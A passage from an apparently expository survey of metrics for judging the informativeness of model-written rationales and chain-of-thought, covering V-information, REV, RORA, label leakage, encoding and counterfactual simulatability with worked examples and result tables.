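A rationale that settles a choice between two equally likely answers provides 0.69 nats. But a restatement settles it too, so Chen and colleagues want only the information beyond a vacuous rationale, *b*:

I(Y; R | b) = I(Y; R, b) − I(Y; b)

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for real text because it depends on the true probability of every answer given every possible rationale, which is unknown. Estimates from samples are unreliable when the data are as complex as sentences.

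Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the encryption, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break it.

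Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of models, V, that the reader is able to use. For each model *f* in the family, *f*[x](y) is the probability that it gives to answer *y* after seeing *x*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over *f* in V of the average of −log *f*[x](y)

V-information is the reduction in that uncertainty when the model sees X instead of nothing (∅):

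I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing the input can add V-information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information but can add a lot of V-information. A good explanation can similarly help a reader who had all the facts but couldn't put them together.

V-information is also much easier to estimate. One trains a model from the family and measures its loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error, which tighten with more data and loosen as the family becomes more complex. Choosing the family involves a tradeoff, because a very flexible model may overfit and a very simple one may miss information in the rationale.

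### Subtracting what a restatement already provides

The last ingredient comes from research on the internal workings of language models. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to know what a network's later layers reveal about a word, such as whether it is a noun, beyond what the word itself reveals. They gave the baseline information to both of the models that they compared. Applied to rationales, this gives

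I_V(R → Y | b) = H_V(Y | b) − H_V(Y | R, b)

Both models see the baseline, so the rationale only needs to supply what is missing. If one model saw only the rationale and the other only the baseline, a rationale could get a negative score for leaving out something the reader already had. For example, "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms" never mentions a refrigerator, so on its own it may predict the answer less well than the baseline does.

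REV applies this to one example at a time. One evaluator, *g′*, learns to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale *b*, and another, *g*, learns to predict it from *b* together with the rationale *r*. The score is

REV = log *g*[r, b](y) − log *g′*[b](y)

Suppose that *g′* gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60:

| Probability from *b* alone | Probability from *b* and *r* | REV | Interpretation |
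|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 nats | The rationale adds support |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | It adds nothing |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | log(0.30/0.60) = −0.69 nats | It points elsewhere |

An accuracy-based measure would score the rise from 0.60 to 0.90 as zero, because "refrigerator" was already the evaluator's top answer. The score for a single example can be negative, even though V-information itself never is. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which introduced scores for single examples, compares this with ordinary mutual information, whose values for individual examples can also be negative.

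The score has an upper limit but no lower limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score in the mushroom example is −log 0.60, or 0.51 nats. If *g′* had assigned a probability of 0.95 instead, the highest possible score would have been 0.05. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task model answered "desk" to a question about where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer, while its rationale said they were in an office. The rationale scored −4.75 because it cut the evaluator's probability for "desk" more than a hundredfold. A few scores like this can greatly lower an average.

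The baseline is also odd because the vacuous rationale already contains the answer. A perfect reader would be almost certain of the answer, so no rationale could add much. REV can therefore be well above zero only when *g′* fails to make full use of the vacuous rationale. This is legitimate in a theory about limited readers, but the score then depends on the evaluator's weaknesses as well as on the rationale.

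### Scores on four data sets

Chen and colleagues used the large version of T5 both as the task model and as the evaluators. They trained the evaluators on correct answers and human-written rationales, and used another model to turn each question and answer into a vacuous sentence. Besides ECQA, CoS-E and e-SNLI, they used QuaRTz, whose questions ask how one quantity affects another and come with a statement of the relevant fact, which serves as the rationale. The average REV scores were:

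| Data set | Human-written rationale, correct answer | T5 rationale for the correct answer | T5 answers, then explains | T5 explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The low scores for the human rationales in CoS-E make sense, because other researchers had already complained about their quality. T5's rationales for the same answers scored higher, though Chen and colleagues found they still contained little new information.

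The scores for e-SNLI are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rationales, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B" and give no reasoning. But the ceiling on the scores may also be responsible. One vacuous rationale in this data set is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", where the word "indicates" strongly suggests that the correct label is "entailment". If *g′* already assigns that label a probability close to 1 given the vacuous rationale, even an excellent rationale must score close to zero.

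QuaRTz has the opposite problem. Its average of 1.39 nats is possible only if *g′* gave the correct answers a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 0.25 or less. Guessing between the two options would give 0.5, and *g′* also had a sentence containing the answer. Perhaps T5 gave some probability to wordings that were not among the options, or was confidently wrong on a few questions. Either way, the high score is not good evidence that QuaRTz has the most informative rationales. Comparisons within a data set are safer, because every rationale for the same question and answer is measured against the same baseline.

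Even within a data set, the scores for T5's own rationales need some caution, because the evaluators were trained on human rationales, which may differ from T5's in style as well as content. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same theory, notes that an average over a subgroup is not strictly V-information, because the subgroup differs from the data on which the model was trained. This caveat applies at least as much to T5's rationales.

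### Agreement with people

Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the four kinds of rationale in the table for 230 ECQA questions. Three workers first decided whether each rationale justified the answer. If they said yes, they rated how much information it added from 0 to 3. A rationale that most of them rejected received −1. The workers ranked the four kinds in the same order as REV. LAS and RQ reversed the last two, giving T5's rationales higher scores when it explained before answering.

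This is modest support for REV, since the result depends on one adjacent pair in a list of four. The workers also did not rate vacuous rationales, the case REV was designed to handle, because Chen and colleagues had taught them to recognise such rationales during training.

In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues used 250 of the GPT-3 rationales for CommonsenseQA that crowdworkers had rated for Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues. They treated a positive REV score as a judgment that the rationale supports the answer, and this matched the human judgments 80% of the time. They report figures of 35% for LAS and 23% for RQ.

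The gap is smaller than it looks, because LAS and RQ gave 56% and 60% of the rationales a score of zero. A zero means only that the evaluator's success did not change, often because it could answer without help. Among rationales with nonzero scores, about four-fifths scored positive under LAS and slightly under three-fifths under RQ. REV's advantage over LAS here is that it almost always gives a nonzero score. The 250 rationales were also of high quality, so labeling them all supportive might have matched human judgments well too.

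Another test used sentences that mentioned the correct answer without explaining it. Chen and colleagues took 250 answers from ECQA and looked up sentences about them in a database of general statements. These sentences had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human rationales for the same questions. REV was therefore clearly higher for relevant rationales, although irrelevant ones still scored above zero on average.

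Some restatements also score well. "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept", offered as the reason for keeping old pictures in an attic, scored 0.34, slightly more than a human rationale in the same set of examples. *RORA* (2024), which introduces a later metric built to resist leakage, criticizes REV more sharply, reporting that merely restating the question scores 0.436 under REV.

### Good support for wrong answers

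REV measures how well a rationale supports the answer it accompanies, even if that answer is wrong. When asked where people normally are when they take a bath, T5 answered "hotel room" and explained that bathing is normally done in hotel rooms. REV gave this rationale 0.32, the same score as a human rationale for why someone with a ticket and a craving for hot dogs would go to a baseball stadium. RQ, which scores rationales only against the correct answer, gave the hotel room rationale −1.

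The same thing happens on a larger scale with chain-of-thought reasoning. Chen and colleagues applied REV to the reasoning steps that two language models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, wrote before answering CommonsenseQA questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Average REV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 77% | 0.92 |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters) | 59% | 0.99 |

LaMDA was wrong much more often than the other model, but its reasoning scored slightly higher. Within each model, the scores for right and wrong answers had similar distributions. Both models usually wrote reasoning that supported the answer they went on to give, whether or not that answer was right. A user therefore could not use a high REV score to decide which answers to trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why chain-of-thought prompting had brought so little improvement on CommonsenseQA. That is plausible,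 but the scores alone cannot show what caused the errors.

Whether a measure should penalize explanations that support a wrong answer depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see the strongest argument it can produce for its mistake, while a student wants to avoid being persuaded by that argument. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy, which helps when comparing whole models but is less useful for a single new question, when nobody knows yet whether the answer is correct.

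False rationales can also score well, since REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. The database sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for parking a car in the driveway, while the human rationale, that a driveway is a place near the house where one can put a car, scored 0.48. The false sentence scored nearly as high because it connects the right words, which is enough to raise T5's confidence in "driveway".

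### Newer models and different baselines

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Chen and colleagues also tried a smaller T5, BART and GPT-2 as evaluators. All four evaluators ranked the four kinds of ECQA rationale in the same order, but their scores varied, and the large T5 gave the highest. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but all four were trained on the same human rationales and would share any bias in them. A modern language model might also identify the answer immediately from the vacuous sentence, leaving little for a rationale to add.

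REV is also inconvenient because using it on a new task requires human rationales to train the evaluators. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) notes this drawback of REV and similar metrics. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep the comparison of log-probabilities, or something close to it, but replace the trained evaluators with a ready-made language model.

*Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts and explain their answers, comes closest to REV. Its score is

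Δ log P = log P(correct answer | input, rationale) − log P(correct answer | input)

The evaluator is Qwen2.5VL-72B, a large model that reads images and text, used without extra training. Ordinary chain-of-thought rationales made it less certain of the correct answer, even though the test included only questions that the task model had answered correctly. On the ChartQA data set, rationales from every method lowered its certainty. *Chart-RVR* suggests that the evaluator had partly memorised this data. If so, any rationale would add little information and could easily distract it.

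Using the bare input as the baseline avoids the oddity of a baseline that contains the answer. But it brings back the original problem, because a rationale consisting only of "so the answer is 42" could score very well. The choice of baseline therefore determines what counts as new. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) makes a similar choice for a different task, rewriting negative thoughts more positively. It calls its metric REV but uses the original thought as the baseline, so a positive score shows that the rationales help to predict the rewritten text, not that they do more than paraphrase it.

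Other researchers score each step of a model's reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses an untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, to measure how much each step changes the predictability of the answer. It uses a separate model to avoid the bias that could arise if a model evaluated itself. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) instead uses the model's own output probabilities to estimate how much each step reduces uncertainty about the answer.

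A fall in uncertainty is not the same as progress towards the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves this with a small example. A model begins with a probability of 0.5 for the correct answer, and its next step moves this to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. In both cases its uncertainty drops from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so the step always looks informative. But the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer is

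½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) = ½ (0.59 − 1.61) = −0.51 nats

A measure based on entropy alone would thus reward a model for becoming more certain of a wrong answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) makes such cases visible by reporting both the overall fall in uncertainty and the gain for the correct answer at each step. Calculating that gain requires already knowing the correct answer.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) addresses repetition more directly. It divides the information that a step and the preceding steps carry about the final answer into four parts: information only the new step provides, information only the earlier steps provide, information both provide, and information that emerges only from combining them. A step that repeats an earlier one should have no unique part. This method measures something close to what REV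 was meant to measure, but it also credits a step that is useful only in combination with earlier ones.

The estimate is coarse, though, because the method turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts these lists into ten clusters, and then uses only the cluster labels. "Cold slows the microbes" and "Cold feeds the microbes" could easily end up in the same cluster, and the method would then treat them as the same step.

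### Asking a judge, or the reader

A simpler alternative is to ask a large language model for a rating. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), which trains models to detect misinformation and explain their verdicts, uses Qwen3-235B to rate from 1 to 5 whether each rationale provides new knowledge beyond the claim. This method needs no training, vacuous sentences or access to probabilities, and it measures new information directly. But the ratings have no unit, and it is unclear whose knowledge they assume. A large model has probably been trained on many texts about mushrooms, microbes and refrigerators, so it has to estimate what would be new to a reader who hasn't read them.

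REV's evaluator has a similar limitation. It stands in for the reader, but when Hase and colleagues took T5's place, they saw that what helps T5 differs from what helps a person. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of explanations for "why" questions such as why the sky is blue, has people judge the explanations instead. GPT-4 writes explanations for different educational backgrounds, and each participant, in the role of a learner, judges whether one offers new information that connects with what they want to know. If its concepts are new but do not fit the learner's prior knowledge, the participant gets an explanation written for the next lower background. An explanation can therefore fail by being too new or too familiar, whereas REV credits anything that raises its evaluator's confidence in the answer.

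## Can a metric tell information from a restated answer?

Yes-or-no questions show the problem of label leakage most clearly. StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps of reasoning, includes the question "Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?" The explanation "The answer is True" gives away the answer without a reason. "Horses are bigger than people" and "People can ride horses" are reasons, but the reader still has to draw the conclusion. If an evaluator only has to predict the answer, the leak will help more than the reasons.

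*RORA*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, proposes a metric of the same name that tries to discount such leaks.

### Why leakage defeats the earlier measures

RQ, the gain in the evaluator's accuracy, has no defence at all, because a leak can bring that accuracy close to 100%.

LAS averages leaking and nonleaking rationales separately, so Hase and colleagues' formula needs at least one rationale in each group. If every rationale ends with "The answer is True" or "The answer is False", the evaluator can always predict the answer from the rationale alone, so the nonleaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. Reporting only the leaking group's average would remove the adjustment for leakage.

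REV can be no higher than −log *g′*[b](y), where *g′* is the evaluator given only the vacuous rationale *b*. The more *b* reveals the answer, the less any rationale can add. Suppose that *b* is "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" and that *g′* therefore gives "True" a probability of 0.99. Even a perfect rationale can then score only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while a confusing one that lowers the probability to 0.5 scores −0.68. The average would mostly reflect how often rationales lower the probability of the correct answer, and would barely distinguish among good ones. This problem especially affects yes-or-no questions, because the vacuous sentence reveals the answer by being affirmative or negative.

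### How RORA works

Jiang and colleagues divide a rationale R into a leaking part, R_L, and the rest, R_R. They want to measure

S(R) = I_V(R_R → Y | X)

This is the usable information that the nonleaking part gives about the answer Y to a reader who already has the question X. The baseline is the question itself, so it doesn't contain the answer. But the two parts are usually entangled in real sentences, so RORA approximates this quantity by training an evaluator to ignore the leaks:

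1. **Find the leaking words.** A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. For StrategyQA, this is FastText, a simple text classifier that mostly ignores word order. RORA averages each word's Integrated Gradients attribution over the whole data set and flags the words above a threshold. The idea is that such a small model can't follow an argument, so it must be relying on giveaways.

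2. **Rewrite the flagged words for each possible answer.** A T5 model learns to fill gaps in a rationale, given the question and an answer. It then refills the flagged gaps once for each possible answer *e*, which produces the data sets Dᵉ = (X, Rᵉ, Y). Only the rationale changes. In the set for "False", "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False", but the correct answer to the Chuck Norris question is still "True".

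3. **Train one evaluator on all the rewritten sets.** Each question now appears with every answer stated, always with the same correct label, so the stated answer no longer helps. The training method is invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a predictor that works equally well across several data sets. It minimises

   L(Φ) = Σₑ [Lᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the evaluator, and Lᵉ(Φ) is its average loss on set *e*, which is low when the evaluator gives the correct answers high probabilities. The second term is a penalty that measures how quickly the loss would change if one multiplied the evaluator's outputs by a number *w* slightly different from 1. The penalty is small only when the same scale suits every set. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accurate prediction.

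4. **Compare it with a model that sees no rationale.** A baseline model, Θ, learns to answer from the question alone. On the original, unedited test rationales,

   RORA = average of [log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)]

   The first term is the evaluator's log-probability for the correct answer with the rationale, and the second is the baseline's without it.

Simply deleting the flagged words leaves gaps that can also leak the answer. In English, "not" usually follows an auxiliary verb, so a gap in that position suggests a negative. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models exploited such clues.

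Training on both the original and the masked rationales doesn't solve the problem either, because a model could use the leak when there is one and reason otherwise. That strategy is optimal on both sets, so training wouldn't force the model to unlearn the leak, whereas rewriting the rationales makes the leak unreliable.

### Results on yes-or-no questions

Jiang and colleagues compared four kinds of rationale for StrategyQA: gold, gold with an added leak, vacuous, and leaky. The gold rationales are lists of relevant facts written by people. The leaky ones consist only of "The answer is True" or "The answer is False". A good metric should score the two gold kinds about the same, and well above the other two.

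| Measure | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5 evaluator | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the two full versions of RORA meet this standard. The third row gives the results when an ordinary evaluator scores the rationales without the first three steps. There, adding a leak raises the gold score from 0.121 to 0.673, close to the 0.69 nats of uncertainty in an even choice between two answers.

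The ceiling can't fully explain REV's poor result. The leaky rationales averaged 0.147, so the average ceiling was at least that high, and *g′* typically gave the correct answer a probability of 0.86 or less. The gold rationales could therefore have scored above zero, but they scored below it. Apparently, T5 didn't fully extract the answer from the vacuous sentences, and "The answer is True" helped it predict the answer more than the facts did.

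RORA doesn't remove leakage completely. With the T5 evaluator, a bare statement of the answer still receives a third of the gold score. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, it receives about 6%, mainly because DeBERTa benefits much more from the facts.

The results also depend on two settings, the threshold and λ. For the DeBERTa version, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 flagged more words and brought the vacuous score down to about zero. Raising λ from 1 to 20 brought the two gold scores together, but values above 100 pushed all the scores towards zero because the evaluator began to unlearn useful features too. Jiang and colleagues found a fairly wide range of settings that worked. Someone with a new data set could look for that range as they did, by adding artificial leaks.

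### Agreement with human ratings

Artificial leaks are cruder than what language models write, so Jiang and colleagues also had four models explain the answers to StrategyQA questions. For 229 questions, three crowdworkers rated each explanation on the scale Chen and colleagues used, from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (adds enough new information).

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
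|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA, T5 evaluator | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA without leak removal | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people do, while REV ranks the worst explanations first. But RQ and the version of RORA without leak removal also match the human order. The agreement therefore supports measuring information against the question alone, but provides little evidence about whether removing leaks helps.

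For individual rationales, RORA's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.37, compared with 0.03 for REV. This is a clear improvement but still modest. Jiang and colleagues don't report the figure for RQ or for RORA without leak removal, which would have shown how much the extra steps contribute.

### Multiple-choice questions

The second task was CommonsenseQA, where each question has its own five options. A word such as "True" no longer gives away the answer to many questions, so Jiang and colleagues replaced FastText with a small network that reads the question and the options separately. They took the gold rationales from ECQA and also scored the lower-quality human rationales in CoS-E.

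| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (ECQA) | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| Gold plus leak | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
| CoS-E | 0.398 | 0.128 | 0.198 | 0.235 |
| Vacuous | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Leaky | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.432 |

REV does well here. It ranks vacuous and leaky rationales far below the gold ones, as Chen and colleagues designed it to do, and scores the vacuous ones near zero. RORA gives the vacuous rationales 0.325, about four-fifths of its score for the human rationales in CoS-E. Either those human rationales are scarcely better than restatements, or RORA missed part of the leak in the vacuous ones. So RORA has a clear advantage over REV on yes-or-no questions but not on multiple-choice ones.

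### Is everything that a small model can exploit a leak?

RORA treats a word as a leak if a small model can use it to guess the answer. But a good reason can also make the answer easy to guess. Suppose "cold" appears mostly in rationales for "refrigerator". A small model would learn the connection, and RORA might flag "cold" in "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms". The version rewritten for "cupboard" might then say "Darkness slows the microbes", while the correct answer is still "refrigerator". Training on such pairs teaches the evaluator to ignore "cold", the word the explanation depends on.

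Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw the distinction that RORA lacks. They study features that predict a label without being enough to determine it, and define two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** how likely the label is to change if one changes the feature.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** how likely adding the feature is to produce the label.

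A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, even though many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, but without "not" there is no contradiction.

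Joshi and colleagues removed each kind of feature from a language model's internal representation and measured the effect on accuracy. Accuracy barely changed when they removed information about an irrelevant punctuation mark, but it fell sharply when they removed information about how many words two sentences shared, which is relevant to whether one follows from the other.

RORA ignores this difference. Its rewritten sets change the flagged words while keeping the label fixed, which amounts to teaching the evaluator that the words' probability of necessity is zero. That is right for "The answer is True" but wrong for "not" or "cold" when the argument depends on them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) similarly separates two definitions of spurious correlation, one based on whether a single feature predicts the label and the other on whether the feature has a direct causal link to it.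 RORA flags words because they predict the label, then treats them as if they had no direct causal link to it.

It is unclear how much harm this does. On StrategyQA, removing leaks lowered the gold rationales' score only from 0.121 to 0.115, so little genuine information was lost. But those rationales are bare lists of facts, which leave the conclusion to the reader. The score for GPT-4's rationales fell much further, from 0.501 to 0.283. They may have contained many leaks, since at least one of the published model-written examples ends with "The answer: yes". Or RORA may have discarded reasoning steps that led directly to the answer. To find out, one could test whether RORA lowers the scores of rationales that people judge to be free of leaks but that still make the answer easy to guess.

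Other measures make the same assumption. LAS counts a rationale as leaking if the evaluator can predict the answer from it alone. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses nearly the same test but calls the result "sufficiency" and treats it as a merit. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them, and penalizes rewrites that make the correct answer much more predictable. This discourages the rewriter from inserting the answer, but could also penalize a very helpful clarification.

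### Leaks in highlighted words

An explanation can also leak the prediction without containing any suspicious words. For example, a method could highlight the first word of every positive film review and the last word of every negative one. The positions of the words would reveal the prediction even if the words themselves were uninformative. Researchers call this encoding. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines it through conditional dependence. Roughly, the choice of what to highlight carries information about the label that the highlighted values do not. The paper also reports encoding in explanations generated by a language model.

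One warning sign is that an evaluator predicts the label better from the selected features than from the entire input. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports this result for attribution methods that used the true label to choose which features mattered. The extra information must have come mainly from the choice of features, since the evaluator's estimation errors were too small to explain the improvement.

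*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X, a detector for encoding whose evaluator learns to predict the label from any subset of the input. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to defeat it. Its test explanations were words from film reviews that are statistically associated with the model's predicted label, chosen without any other access to the model. With only ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough for the explanations to pass as genuine. RORA might well flag such words, because it detects this kind of association, but it would also flag them in a genuine explanation.

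### Training costs and open-ended answers

RORA requires a lot of training. Each source of rationales needs its own small model, rewriting model and evaluator, and each data set needs a baseline, so comparing four language models on one data set takes 13 training runs. Each language model must also first write enough rationales to train on. This makes RORA impractical for checking a single new explanation.

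It also needs a list of possible answers, because it rewrites the rationales for each one. StrategyQA questions have two possible answers and CommonsenseQA questions have five, but a request to summarise a report or plan a holiday has no such list. One could sample some alternative answers, but the result would depend on which ones were chosen.

Several papers use simpler checks that look for the answer itself. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds the earliest point at which a model's reasoning states the correct answer. It uses exact matching for competition problems with whole-number answers and a language model as judge for other tasks. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates an answer-first rate, the share of reasoning texts that state the correct answer within their first 20%. In one comparison, the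 rate was 48.7% for a model trained on reasoning written with the answer in view and 36.5% for one trained on reasoning written without it.

These checks need no extra training and would not penalise "cold" for suggesting a refrigerator. But they don't measure how much information remains once the answer is set aside. The 36.5% rate also shows that an early answer doesn't prove a leak, since a model may make a good guess and then check it.

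Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, offer measures that work with open-ended answers. They study reasoning that a model writes after seeing both a question Q and its answer A, which developers use to train other models. Lexical anchoring measures how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning R. Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word it writes. Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the initial uncertainty about the answer that the reasoning removes:

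A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)], limited to values from 0 to 1

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's words. The numerator is the same kind of gain that *Chart-RVR* treats as a sign of an informative rationale, but Peng and colleagues want it to be low. They accept that valid reasoning should make the answer more predictable, and regard only a disproportionately high score as suspicious. They don't say how high a score must be to count as disproportionate.

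Their experiments also show that looking for particular words can miss how much a model depends on the answer. When they told a model not to reveal the answer until the end, it used slightly fewer of the answer's words (lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 40.2 on a normalised scale) but depended more on the answer (trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5). All three scores fell when they had the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values.

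Models trained on the outlined reasoning also did better on most tests. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 56.3 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 50.8 after training on ordinary answer-guided reasoning. This suggests that the outline didn't lower anchoring by removing useful content, although it may have improved the reasoning in other ways.

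## Does an explanation help predict the model's other answers?

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation makes it possible to predict a model's answers to related questions. For example, a bank officer who reads why a model rejected one loan applicant will probably want to know how it would treat the next one. To measure counterfactual simulatability, an evaluator gives a simulator, which can be a person or another model, a question and the task model's answer, with or without the task model's explanation. The simulator then predicts the task model's answer to a related question, called the counterfactual input. The evaluator puts that question to the task model and checks the prediction.

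Unlike the simulator in LAS, this one already knows the answer being explained, so an explanation that merely restates it adds nothing.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that devised REV, proposed two measures in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Both start from the related questions to which an explanation implies an answer:

precision = share of these questions on which the implied answer matches the task model's actual answer

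generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Suppose the model in the mushroom example explains its answer with "Anything fresh belongs in the refrigerator." This implies that it will also answer "refrigerator" for fresh milk, strawberries, fish and bread. If it does so for the first three but answers "bread box" for the bread, precision is 3/4. The narrower explanation "Fresh mushrooms belong in the refrigerator" might reach a precision of 1, but its generality is low because it covers only questions about mushrooms, which resemble one another. Evaluating precision alone would therefore favour explanations that imply little about the model's other answers.

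Neither measure shows whether the simulator needed the explanation. Most people would guess without an explanation that a model will say fresh milk goes in the refrigerator, so an explanation can have high precision just because the questions were easy.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues deal with this by having each simulator predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain:

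NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible, so NSG is the net share of the simulator's errors that the explanation removes. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if accuracy stays the same, and negative if the explanation causes more errors than it removes.

If an explanation raises simulators' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. A rise from 0.95 to 0.965 also gives 0.30, because 0.015 is 30% of the remaining 0.05. But the second score is much less reliable. If chance adds one percentage point to the accuracy with the explanation, the first score rises to 0.33 and the second to 0.50. Evaluators should therefore be wary of NSG when simulators already predict nearly all of the model's answers correctly.

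The result also depends on the choice of related questions. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* in which a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, giving their weights as two grams and one gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't indicate.

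Editing one detail at a time can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier editing method on medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

To avoid such cases, Mayne and colleagues mostly paired real records. They took six data sets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The related question came from another record in the same data set that differed in at most two features. A seventh data set consisted of computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each of the seven data sets supplied 1,000 pairs.

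Eighteen language models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as simulators. Explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The table below gives some of the results, in percent. Its last column is the share of cases in which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation.

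| Task model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Gemma 3 4B, with only four billion parameters, had the best score, 36.5%. Asking for longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, may matter more. NSG generally rose during these stages in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions.

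Mayne and colleagues ran the experiments in January 2026, and the newest of the 18 models date from late 2025. The leading companies' models showed no clear trend by size, so these results give little basis for predicting how good their successors' explanations will be.

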